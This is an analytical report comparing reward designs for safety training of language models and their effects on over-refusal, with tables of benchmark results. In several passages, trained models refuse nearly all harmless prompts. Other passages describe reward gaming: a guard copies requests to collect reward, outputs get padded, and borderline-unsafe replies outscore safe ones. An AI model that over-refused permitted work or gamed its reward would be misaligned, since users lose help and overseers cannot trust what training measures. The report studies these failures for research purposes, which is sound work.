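Each bracket is 1 if the description fits the reply and 0 otherwise. The bonus is based on a reward model's helpfulness scores for all eight replies to the prompt, which the program standardises within the group, as GRPO does. An answer's bonus is its standardised score if that is positive and zero if it is negative. A refusal never gets a bonus, so a reply that refuses a harmless prompt loses both the bonus and r_a.

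Cutting off the negative values keeps the two parts of the reward from working against each other. Without the cut-off, if r_a is 1, a clumsy answer 1.5 standard deviations below the mean would lose more than a refusal, and the model would learn to refuse questions that it answers badly. Comparing replies within the group also helps a model that refuses too much. If seven of eight replies refuse and get the same low helpfulness score, the one answer gets a bonus of √7, or about 2.6. If all eight answer, the bonuses only distinguish good answers from poor ones.

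The training set had about 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless prompts, plus XSTest, and training took fewer than 200 steps.

| Model | Successful attacks, before and after (%) | Harmless prompts answered, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.6 → 6.4 | 88.9 → 91.3 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 14.0 → 2.4 | 88.9 → 91.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1 → 0.3 | 96.3 → 93.1 |

The attacks come from WildGuardTest, which contains both plain and disguised harmful requests. The harmless prompts come from CoCoNot, a benchmark with requests that resemble ones a model should decline. Zhang and colleagues say their method breaks the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Their results support this for the two smaller models, but the largest model became safer and also refused more harmless requests. On that model, an earlier method called Circuit Breakers, which interrupts harmful output by changing the model's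 internal representations, allowed 0.9% of the attacks and answered 98.9% of the harmless prompts.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, used GRPO and did not score refusals as such. On harmful prompts, a moderation model gives the answer a harm score s between 0 and 1, and the reward depends only on that score. On harmless prompts, a general preference model scores the answer:

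harmful prompt: 1 if s < 0.1, otherwise 1 − s

harmless prompt: σ(preference score)

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reply in the wrong format gets zero in both cases. The penalty for over-refusal varies with the preference model's score. If the model scores an answer 4 and a polite refusal 2, the rewards are 0.98 and 0.88. If it scores the refusal −2 instead, the refusal's reward falls to 0.12.

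Kim and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts and varied the share of harmful ones from 10% to 90%. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer, more likely to refuse and briefer in its reasoning. This fits the arithmetic of GRPO, in which the number of prompts of each kind matters more than the size of their rewards. Adding harmless prompts from OR-Bench that only looked harmful reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

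They recommend separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, but their own ablation gives this only limited support. When they used the preference model alone to score replies to every prompt, the resulting models lay close to the same curve of safety against refusal as the models with separate rewards. Separate rewards let the designer reach a wider range of points along the curve, including safer ones, but did not clearly improve the balance between safety and refusal at any point.

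Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, trained three Qwen3 models that can look up written safety rules before they reply. Their prompts are either harmful or "sensitive", meaning allowed but likely to look harmful. The reward is

R = P_h·P_f·(R_s + R_c − P_r)

The safety reward, R_s, gives a safe reply 1.5 on a harmful prompt and 0.5 on a sensitive one, and gives an unsafe reply 0. R_c gives 1.0 for complying with a sensitive prompt. P_r subtracts 0.4 for each faulty lookup, P_h sets the reward to zero if the model falsely reports having looked up a rule, and P_f penalises formatting errors.

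Without lookup faults, refusing a sensitive prompt earns 0.5 and answering it safely earns 1.5. A model that can only answer or refuse should therefore answer whenever the chance of harm, p, is below 40%, the point where the expected gain from answering, (1 − p)·1.0, equals the expected loss, p·1.5. The training set had about two harmful prompts for every five sensitive ones, so 29% were harmful. Refusing everything would earn 0.79 on average, compared with 1.07 for answering everything, so it is not an attractive shortcut here.

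The training had two stages. The models first imitated examples written by stronger models, and reinforcement learning with this reward followed.

| Qwen3-4B | Safe replies, average of five benchmarks (%) | Over-refusal, average of five benchmarks (%) | Over-refusal, hard OR-Bench prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.7 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| After imitation | 96.0 | 16.3 | 47.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 98.9 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

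Most of the gain in safety came from imitation, which also made the model refuse far too much. Reinforcement learning then removed the extra refusals. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models changed in the same way. In a variant without rule lookup, reinforcement learning alone left a safety gap of more than 10 percentage points, so the reward does not work equally well from every starting point. The size of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain, because models from the Qwen team's Qwen3Guard family provided the safety and compliance scores in training and judged the final tests. The sensitive training prompts also came from OR-Bench, which may explain part of the very large drop on its hard subset.

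A small action penalty can have a strong effect. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the 4-billion-parameter model was looking up rules too often, so they subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each lookup on sensitive prompts. Within 50 steps, the model had stopped looking up rules on those prompts. This is probably because once all replies to a sensitive prompt earn 1.5, the penalty is the only difference left between their rewards, and GRPO scales it up to have as much effect as a large difference would.

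### Training on harmful prompts alone

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a direct test of what happens with and without a penalty for refusing. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak with two different rewards. The guard-only reward gives 1 if Qwen3Guard judges both the model's reasoning and its reply to be safe, and 0 otherwise. The hybrid reward starts from a helpfulness score H, given by another model:

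unsafe reasoning or reply: H, but at most −10

refusal: H, but at most −5

anything else: H

The team tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. To avoid relying on the judge used in training, they measured safety with two others, WildGuard and the much larger Qwen3-235B.

| Qwen3-4B | Safe, WildGuard (%) | Safe, Qwen3-235B (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning: original | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 |
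| Without reasoning: guard-only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 |
| Without reasoning: hybrid | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 |
| With reasoning: original | 59.0 | 43.8 | 6.5 |
| With reasoning: guard-only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 |
| With reasoning: hybrid | 97.4 | 83.4 | 6.2 |

A high refusal rate can be appropriate on a test set that is 90% harmful. But if the 96.6% rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only model without reasoning must have refused at least about 64% of the harmless ones. It had evidently learned to refuse nearly everything, which is expected when the reward counts only unsafe replies.

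The hybrid reward penalises refusals even when the prompt is harmful. A refusal earns −5 and an unsafe reply earns −10. If a helpful, safe reply would score 0, and an attempt to write one turns out unsafe with probability q, the expected reward for trying is −10q, which is better than refusing when q is below 50%. Consistent with this, the trained models had a refusal rate of 5.3% and gave at least 94% of the harmful prompts something other than a refusal. WildGuard judged nearly all the replies safe, so many of them must have been safe alternatives or partial answers.

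The safety of the hybrid model's replies is less certain, because Qwen3-235B judged 13.5% of them unsafe and WildGuard only 1.9%. The two judges hardly differed on the guard-only model, whose replies were nearly all refusals. Refusals are easy to classify, but judging a partial answer to a harmful request requires deciding how much information is too much. A developer who penalises refusals this heavily therefore depends more on the accuracy of the safety judge.

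Kim and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained the model only on harmful prompts. The reward quickly reached its maximum, the replies became short, and the model refused harmless requests too. Their safety reward gave the maximum score to any harmless text. If a user asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, an apology, a blank reply and an irrelevant remark that cocktails are sweet would all earn the same reward.

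Training only on harmful requests does not always make models refuse more safe ones. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, trained two models with 8 billion parameters on 500 harmful requests. The reward was -1 for complying, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for a refusal with written reasoning. On XSTest, the share of safe questions that the models did not refuse rose slightly, from 88.0% to 89.1% for one and from 88.8% to 91.2% for the other. Jin and colleagues credit the KL penalty and the higher reward for reasoned refusals. Training also lasted only about eight updates (one pass over the 500 requests with a batch size of 64), which may have been too few for the models to learn to refuse everything.

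### What partial help earns

The designs differ most in how they treat a safe completion, which this report calls a partial answer. The table assumes a correct format and no lookup faults. H is a helpfulness score, z is that score relative to the group, and s is the harm score.

| Design | Harmful prompt: refusal | Harmful prompt: safe partial answer | Harmful prompt: full answer | Harmless prompt: refusal | Harmless prompt: partial answer | Harmless prompt: full answer |
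|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Based Rewards, weights set by hand | H + 1 | H − 1/3 | H − 1 | H − 1/3 | H + about 1/3 | H + 1 |
| AlphaAlign | r_a | 0, or r_a with a refusal phrase | 0 | −r_a | z if positive, or −r_a with a refusal phrase | z if positive |
| Kim and colleagues | 1 | 1 if s < 0.1 | 1 − s | σ(H), usually low | σ(H) | σ(H), usually high |
| Adaptive Safe Context Learning | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 if it counts as complying, otherwise 0.5 | 1.5 |
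| Qwen3Guard, guard-only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (no such prompts in training) | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3Guard, hybrid | at most −5 | H | at most −10 | at most −5 (no such prompts in training) | H | H |
| Jin and colleagues | 0, or 1 with reasoning | −1 if it counts as complying | −1 | no such prompts in training | – | – |

Rule-Based Rewards discourage partial help wherever the policy calls for a hard refusal. In Mu and colleagues' simplified example, any reply that answers part of such a request falls into the lowest tier, below even a refusal that lectures the user. In the five-class version, a safe partial answer scores −1/3 because it is the wrong kind of reply but contains nothing forbidden. That is higher than the score for bomb instructions, but the total reward still favors a refusal unless the partial answer's helpfulness score makes up the 4/3-point difference.

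AlphaAlign's program detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry", so the reward depends on wording. A reply to a harmful prompt that begins "I can't give exact figures" and continues with safety advice counts as a refusal and earns r_a. The same advice without the opening phrase earns no more than the full harmful instructions would. On a harmless prompt, a helpful answer that contains "I'm sorry" loses r_a. Zhang and colleagues also used this phrase check, followed by a guard model, to measure how many attacks succeeded, so the measurement may misclassify some of the same replies.

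Under the rewards of Kim and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, a safe partial answer to a harmful prompt earns as much as a refusal. This should favour the partial answer when a model is unsure whether a prompt is labelled harmful, because a partial answer would also earn something on a harmless prompt. In practice, some partial answers will contain harm, so refusals will earn more on average on harmful prompts. Suppose that a model responds to a harmful prompt with four refusals and four partial answers, and the moderation model gives one of the partial answers a harm score of 0.3. That answer earns 0.7 and the other seven replies earn 1. With GRPO, the advantages are −2.65 for that answer and +0.38 for each of the others. The refusals together gain 1.5 and the partial answers together lose 1.5, although three of the four partial answers were safe. The reward for harmful prompts does not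 offset this, because it ignores how useful a partial answer is. Only the harmless prompts in the training mix can do so, through their influence on the model's general habits.

Dual-use prompts are hard to fit into any scheme with two labels. If a developer labels the fireworks question harmful, AlphaAlign gives the highest reward to a refusal. If the developer labels it harmless, AlphaAlign and Kim and colleagues' design score only how helpful the answer is, so the full firing specifications may well earn the most. Adaptive Safe Context Learning also checks the safety of replies to allowed prompts. If the developer labeled the question "sensitive", a safe partial answer that counts as complying would earn 1.5. The full specifications would earn 1.0 if the guard judged them unsafe, and a refusal would earn only 0.5.

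## What changes when safety multiplies helpfulness?

Yuan and colleagues developed safe-completion training at OpenAI for GPT-5. The method scores each reply for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores, without needing each prompt to be labeled harmful or harmless. A reply to the fireworks question earns a high reward only if it is useful and stays within the content policy.

### Teaching three kinds of reply

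The method builds on deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to train o1 and o3 to reason about the content policy before they reply. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category's specification defines which replies are unsafe.

Training begins with supervised examples. To create one, OpenAI adds the specification to a prompt and has a reasoning model consult it, think through the request and write a reply. A judge model, which also has the specification, filters out unsafe replies. OpenAI then trains the new model on the original prompt, the reasoning and the reply, but leaves out the specification so that the model has to learn what it requires.

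Under deliberative alignment, the reasoning model had to choose between complying and refusing. Safe-completion training gives it three options. It answers directly if the request is harmless. If the policy restricts the content without forbidding it, the model writes a safe completion, which gives general guidance but no operational detail. If it cannot safely fulfil even part of the request, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. In one published example, a user asks whether they could pay for chewing gum and walk out with earbuds in their bag. The model declines to advise, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

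OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit wrongdoing. The old policy was based on whether a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new one, a reply is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, for instance through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting or sensitive data. A user who asks about car thieves' most effective tactics may therefore get a broad overview of well-known methods. But if a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that the policy otherwise allows.

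### Multiplying the two scores

Reinforcement learning follows, with two reward models that read the prompt and the final reply but not the model's reasoning. The first gives a safety score s, which is 1 for a reply that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a borderline case of low severity. The second gives a helpfulness score h from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high h through direct helpfulness, by doing what the user asked, or through indirect helpfulness, by offering relevant alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal. The reward is

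r = h × s

With some invented scores, three replies to the fireworks question come out as follows.

| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full firing specifications | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial answer without the figures | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

On a harmless prompt, such as the Python question, nearly any reply has s = 1, so the reward equals h. A bare refusal earns 0.9 less than a full answer, so the product penalises over-refusal without a separate term.

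The product has no separate penalty for unsafe compliance either. Suppose a full answer with h = 1 has a probability q of being a severe violation (s = 0) and is otherwise safe (s = 1). Its expected reward is 1 − q. If the model could instead write a safe reply with helpfulness h₀, answering in full is better whenever

q < 1 − h₀

The break-even probability of violation is 40% when the alternative is the partial answer worth 0.6, and 90% when it is the bare refusal worth 0.1. By violating the policy, the model loses only the reward it could have earned with a safe reply, so a model that can only refuse bluntly has little to lose. If a good redirection earned 0.9, answering in full would be better only if the chance of violation were below 10%. The helpfulness scores given to alternatives therefore affect how cautious the trained model becomes.

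Unlike p in the earlier decision rule, which was the probability that a request was harmful, q is the probability that the safety model will find a violation in a particular text. The language model has to estimate q, and it can learn to do so from repeated scoring.

### Borderline and severe violations

A fourth reply to the fireworks question might include a few figures that slightly exceed what the policy allows, and score h = 0.95 and s = 0.7. Its reward would be 0.665, more than the 0.6 for the safe partial answer. If the program compared these four replies as GRPO does, the advantages would be about +1.10 for the borderline reply, +0.88 for the safe partial answer, −0.82 for the refusal and −1.16 for the full specifications. Training would therefore teach the model to give slightly too much detail.

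A reply with s = 0.7 gets a higher reward than the safe partial answer whenever its helpfulness exceeds 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. A designer could prevent this by squaring s, which would cut the borderline reply's reward to 0.47, or by having the safety model score borderline violations lower.

The second limit is that the reward cannot fall below 0, however severe the violation. A reply with s = 0 earns 0, and so does a safe but useless reply, such as a blank one. Yuan and colleagues describe the reward as penalising more severe violations more heavily, but a recipe for a pathogen and a much less dangerous definite violation both earn 0. A bare refusal could also earn 0. It gets the lowest helpfulness grade on the four-point scale that Yuan and colleagues use for evaluation, and if the training score set that grade to 0, refusing to explain how to make a bomb would earn no more than explaining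 it.

If all the sampled replies to a prompt are severe violations, they all get a reward of 0, and a program that learns by comparing replies within a group learns nothing from them. The supervised examples make this less likely.

### How a sum would score the same replies

Yuan and colleagues present safe completions as the next step after Rule-Based Rewards, which add safety terms to a helpfulness score. A simple reward of that kind is h + w·s, where w is the weight on safety. The table compares this sum with the product h·s.

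| Reply | h | s | Product | Sum, w = 0.3 | Sum, w = 1 | Sum, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Borderline reply | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.665 | 1.16 | 1.65 | 2.35 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 2.10 |
| Blank reply | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With a weight of 0.3, the sum ranks the full specifications above the safe partial answer, which the product never does. With a weight of 1, the sum has the same two faults as the product. It ranks the borderline reply first and gives the full specifications the same score as a blank reply. A weight of 2 corrects both faults.

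The weight in the sum also controls how much risk is worth taking, and the product has no equivalent setting. Under the sum, a full answer beats a safe alternative when q is below (1 − h₀)/w. At w = 1, this threshold is the same as under the product. Doubling w halves the threshold, so the model should switch from the full answer to the partial one at a 20% chance of violation instead of 40%.

If the weight w is too large, over-refusal returns. Suppose the safety model scores the partial answer 0.9 instead of 1. A bare refusal then gets a higher reward than the partial answer once w exceeds 5. Under the product, the partial answer would still get 0.54 and the refusal 0.1. The product is therefore less sensitive to small errors by the safety model, for the same reason that it penalizes small violations only lightly.

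The product also helps when every reply to a bomb request is a severe violation. Under the sum, the replies would still differ in h, so training would favour the most useful instructions. The product gives every reply 0, so training favours none of them. This protection depends on safety scores of exactly zero. If the safety model gave each reply 0.05, the more useful instructions would again score slightly higher, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would make that small difference count as much as a large one.

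### Tests against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared the complete method, including the supervised examples and the reward, with refusal training. They did not isolate the effect of multiplying safety by helpfulness, so their results cannot show whether a well-weighted sum would have worked as well.

A controlled comparison used two models built like o4-mini, with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same data for the rest of their training. One learned to comply or refuse, and the other learned safe completions. A second comparison used two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

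The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illicit wrongdoing. Each model wrote four replies to each prompt. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, judged whether each reply broke the policy, and rated the safe replies for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. In the production pair, safety rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and helpfulness rose in all three groups.

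The two production models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the controlled pair to isolate the effect of the training method. That works for dual-use prompts, where both pairs improved, but not for the production pair's 10-point gain on malicious prompts, which the controlled pair did not show. GPT-5's other improvements may well account for that gain.

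The helpfulness ratings need careful interpretation because they exclude unsafe replies. Suppose a refusal-trained model fully answers five of ten dual-use prompts and bluntly refuses the rest. If the grader finds three of the answers unsafe, the average covers only two full answers at 4 points and five refusals at 1 point, which gives 1.9. Counting all ten replies would give 2.5. The large gain on malicious prompts also reflects the rating scale, on which safety advice and useful alternatives score higher than a bare refusal. Safe-completion training directly rewards including them.

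All these scores came from OpenAI's own graders, who applied OpenAI's policy. As a check, Yuan and colleagues hired external reviewers to compare replies to 2,000 of the prompts, all on illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of replies without seeing the policy or knowing which model had written which reply.

| Human ratings | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
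|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies judged safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Mean safety rating (0–3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Share of comparisons judged more helpful | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The best evidence for the method comes from reviewers who directly chose the more helpful of two replies, which avoids the problem of averaging over safe replies only. In the controlled pair, they favoured safe completions by 53% to 30%, and the rest were ties. They also preferred safe completions when asked which reply better balanced helping with avoiding harm. The gain in safety is statistically significant but small. Reviewers without specialist training may miss a technical detail that makes a reply dangerous, so their ratings are less informative for subjects such as virology.

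### Milder failures

One exception was malicious prompts about illicit wrongdoing, where the safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the additional failures were probably of low severity. A model that tries to offer something useful has more chances to go slightly too far than one that only apologises, and multiplying safety by helpfulness still rewards some replies that do.

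A reasoning model graded the severity of harm in each reply as negligible, low, moderate or high, considering both how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. The grader did not see the content policy. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe replies were more often graded negligible or low. Human raters also found 33% fewer clearly unsafe replies from the safe-completion model in the controlled pair and 50% fewer in the production pair.

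If a model produced more mild failures and the same number of severe ones, severe failures would make up a smaller share of its unsafe replies, but the model would be no safer. Yuan and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis over all replies and still found a shift towards lower severity.

A separate biology test used 620 prompts to which a fully detailed reply could help someone cause biological harm, mixed with harmless prompts that looked similar. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's. Because GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies, its rate of moderately or highly harmful replies across all prompts was less than about a third of o3's. Here too,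 the comparison includes the effects of everything else that changed between the two models.

### Results in later models

OpenAI used safe-completion training for all the GPT-5 models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) credits this training with making gpt-5-main, the faster model that answers most questions, significantly safer than GPT-4o on violent and nonviolent illicit requests. The same model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, although OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual content violations to be of low severity. The method should help with illicit requests because they are often ambiguous, but there was no controlled comparison to confirm that it caused the gains.

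OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the safety measures for the next release were largely the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a similar approach to that of earlier models in the series and reports significant gains over GPT-5.2 on nonviolent illicit requests and self-harm.

By September 2026, "safe completions" had become a standard heading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens its model-safety results with a section on them and uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure, which is the share of cases in which neither the reply nor the model's actions break the policy. A bare refusal counts as safe, so a high rate does not show that the model gives useful partial answers. In the biology tests, the safe completion scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, are the same as the scores that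 OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) labeled "not unsafe".

The biology tests also measure over-refusal. The table combines results from the two cards and leaves out Terra and Luna, the cheaper versions of GPT-5.6.

| Model | Safe replies, severe-risk biology prompts | Safe replies, dual-use biology prompts | Benign biology prompts not over-refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.848 |
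| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.696 |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.989 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.978 |

From each model to the next, safety and over-refusal rose or fell together. GPT-5.4 was safer than its predecessor but refused about 30% of the benign prompts. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of them but were slightly less safe. Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol but refused more benign prompts. Astra still scores better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, so there was progress over several releases. The reward may have contributed little to this progress. OpenAI added training data for GPT-5.6 on requests where earlier models had misjudged what to refuse, and did further robustness work of this kind for Astra.

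According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra achieves a Pareto improvement, meaning it handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. The evidence comes from difficult conversations in ChatGPT use and from human testers who tried to provoke unsafe replies. In biology, however, OpenAI notes that Astra over-refuses slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter biology policy that the company can switch on in high-risk situations. When switched on, the policy limits the model to safe completions on a wider range of dual-use prompts, and the model's safe completion rate is 0.977. Since s measures compliance with a policy, a developer can change what counts as safe without changing the formula.

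Training a model to judge its own output should make it harder to fool with an innocent-sounding request, but the evidence on deliberate attacks is mixed. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to get past earlier GPT models. On high-risk biology, GPT-5.5 Thinking withheld unsafe help in 11.5% of the attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.8% and Astra in 97.3%. The low figures exaggerate the earlier models' weakness, because the attacks were written to target them and OpenAI tested all the models without the filters used in deployment. OpenAI attributes Astra's result to its robustness training. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, reached 73.8%, but OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

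SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of benign requests, compared with 99%. SecureBio counts a reply as a refusal if it does not substantively answer the question, which would include many redirections. It found that the GPT-5.6 Sol replies not counted as refusals varied considerably in risk. Some of Astra's replies to the other 17.1% of requests may therefore be safe partial answers, which the refusal rate does not distinguish from harmful ones.

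## What makes a model rewrite instead of refusing?

A developer who cannot retrain the main model to write safe completions can add a second model to do the rewriting. The second model needs its own reward, which should be higher for a rewrite than for a refusal when a safe version of the request exists. The model should not be rewarded for changing the Python question or for salvaging a request for bomb instructions.

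### Four labels and five reward terms

IntentionReasoner, a guard model from Shen and colleagues at Fudan University, lists the good and harmful intentions a request might serve, labels the request, and rewrites it.

| Label | Meaning | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Completely unharmful | No potential for harm | The guard may clarify the wording and passes the request on |
| Borderline unharmful | Mostly harmless, with a slight risk of misuse | The guard may clarify the wording and passes the request on |
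| Borderline harmful | High-risk topic or ambiguous intent | The guard removes the risky part and passes the request on |
| Completely harmful | Clear intent to cause harm | The guard writes "No modification needed" and the system rejects the request |

Reinforcement learning then scores each output with a sum of five terms:

total = format + label + rewrite safety + rewrite utility + length

The format term is 1 if every part of the output is in its proper place and 0 otherwise. The label term is 1 for the correct label and 0.5 for some near misses. The guard gets half credit for confusing the two unharmful labels or the two borderline labels, in either direction. It also gets half credit for calling a completely harmful request borderline harmful, but nothing for calling a borderline harmful request completely harmful. Only the completely harmful label leads to rejection, so the guard loses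 more reward for a mistaken rejection than for a mistaken rewrite.

The safety term is 1 if WildGuard classifies the new request as safe. It is also 1 if the original request was completely harmful and the output is "No modification needed".

The utility term measures whether the rewrite leads to a good reply. A language model answers the rewritten request and a reward model scores the answer. For the two unharmful labels, the reward model compares the answer with the user's original request, so a rewrite that changes the question tends to score badly. For borderline harmful requests, half the score comes from comparing the answer with the original request and half from comparing it with the rewrite. Completely harmful requests earn no utility. The program then rescales scores within each group of eight outputs so the best gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

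The length term adds at most 1 point. Of that, 0.8 points depend on how long the new request is compared with the original. The score drops only if the new request is more than three times as long as a 20-token original, or more than one and a half times as long as a 200-token original. The other 0.2 points reward shorter answers.

### Why rejecting a borderline request earns less

The table shows the sum of all terms except length, assuming that a rejected request has the lowest utility in its group. The utility score u lies between 0 and 1.

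| Correct label | Guard's output | Format | Label | Safety | Utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely harmful | Rejection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Completely harmful | Safe rewrite labelled borderline harmful | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Borderline harmful | Safe rewrite, correctly labelled | 1 | 1 | 1 | u | 3 + u |
| Borderline harmful | Rejection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rewriting a bomb request therefore costs half a point, while rejecting a request that the guard should have rewritten costs at least two. Suppose the guard cannot tell which of the two harmful labels the fireworks question has, and gives "completely harmful" a probability of p. Rejecting earns 3p + (1 − p) on average. A safe rewrite labelled borderline harmful earns 2.5p + (3 + u)(1 − p). Rejecting is better only when

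p > (2 + u)/(2.5 + u)

which is 80% for u = 0 and 86% for u = 1. If the guard got no half credit for calling a completely harmful request borderline, the threshold would be between 67% and 75%. The half credit thus widens the band in which rewriting is the best action, and most of the remaining incentive comes from what a mistaken rejection loses.

The trained guard may rewrite less often than these figures suggest. Shen and colleagues keep GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. This shrinks the difference between a half-point gap and a two-point gap, and can move the threshold towards 50%.

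Another weakness of the safety term is that WildGuard checks the new request but not the answer it produces. The reward model gives a high score to an answer that satisfies the original question, so the highest-scoring rewrite of the fireworks question is one that WildGuard accepts and that still draws out as much of the requested information as possible. A designer wants this as long as WildGuard classifies the rewrite correctly, but a mildly worded request for the same firing figures would also earn the full reward if WildGuard failed to flag it.

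### Copying, padding and changes of meaning

No term in the reward penalizes the guard for rewriting itself. On a harmless request, a copy of the original wording and a successful rewrite both earn the points for format, label and safety, so their rewards differ only in the utility and length terms.

When Shen and colleagues trained on requests that were too hard to improve, the guard began copying the original request to collect the reward. Copying is the safest choice when most rewrites make the answer worse. The researchers therefore had the supervised model write four versions of each harmless request and kept only requests for which one, two or three versions led to a better answer than the original. They favoured requests with three better versions and presented the easier ones first. This selection lets the guard practise successful rewriting, but it leaves out harmless requests that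 were better left unchanged.

Without the length term, the guard's average output also grew steadily during training to between 500 and 550 tokens, compared with 200 to 300 when the term was included. Shen and colleagues added the part of the term that covers answers because the reward model tends to score long answers higher.

In one example, a user asks a harmless question about where to find the tax records of Princess Mononoke, a character in an animated film. The guard labels the question borderline unharmful and turns it into two questions about legal ways to obtain such records and alternatives to unauthorised methods. An answer to the original would probably have pointed out that she does not exist, but the new version, which has four times as many words, treats her privacy as a real concern.

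For borderline harmful requests, half of the utility score rates the answer against the rewrite, so it does not measure whether the rewrite kept the original meaning. Suppose one rewrite of the fireworks question asks how licensed operators choose firing equipment, and the answer scores 4 against the original and 8 against the rewrite, an average of 6. A second rewrite asks what fireworks are made of. Its answer scores only 1 against the original but 12 against the rewrite, because the question is easy, so the second rewrite wins with an average of 6.5. Rescaling can also exaggerate small differences. If the eight raw scores all lie between 10.0 and 10.1, the best still gets a full point more than the worst, as much as a safe rewrite gains over an unsafe one.

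### What reinforcement learning added

Shen and colleagues compared guards that had only learned from examples with guards that had also gone through reinforcement learning.

| Guard | Detection F1 | Successful jailbreaks (%) | Rewrite quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, examples only | 92.7 | 2.8 | 7.44 |
| 1.5B, with reinforcement learning | 97.0 | 3.6 | 7.89 |
| 3B, examples only | 93.3 | 4.6 | 7.76 |
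| 3B, with reinforcement learning | 99.2 | 5.4 | 8.05 |
| 7B, examples only | 93.8 | 0.4 | 8.02 |
| 7B, with reinforcement learning | 99.4 | 0.5 | 8.51 |

Detection F1 combines errors on harmful and harmless requests across six benchmarks. Reinforcement learning cut the 7B guard's rate of missed harmful requests from 4.7% to 1.2% and its over-refusal rate from 4.1% to zero. On OR-Bench, its over-refusal rate fell from 12.6% to zero.

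These figures overstate the guard's performance for two reasons. First, WildGuard judged the safety of rewrites in both training and testing, so reinforcement learning may have taught the guard to write what WildGuard in particular rates as safe. Second, the test counts over-refusal only when the guard labels a harmless request completely harmful and rejects it. Rewriting the Python question as one about keeping snakes would not count. Conventional guards sort requests only into safe and unsafe, so every harmless request they mislabel counts as over-refusal. This difference in counting explains part of the gap between IntentionReasoner's 99.4 and the 77.9 of GuardReasoner 8B, the best conventional guard in the comparison.

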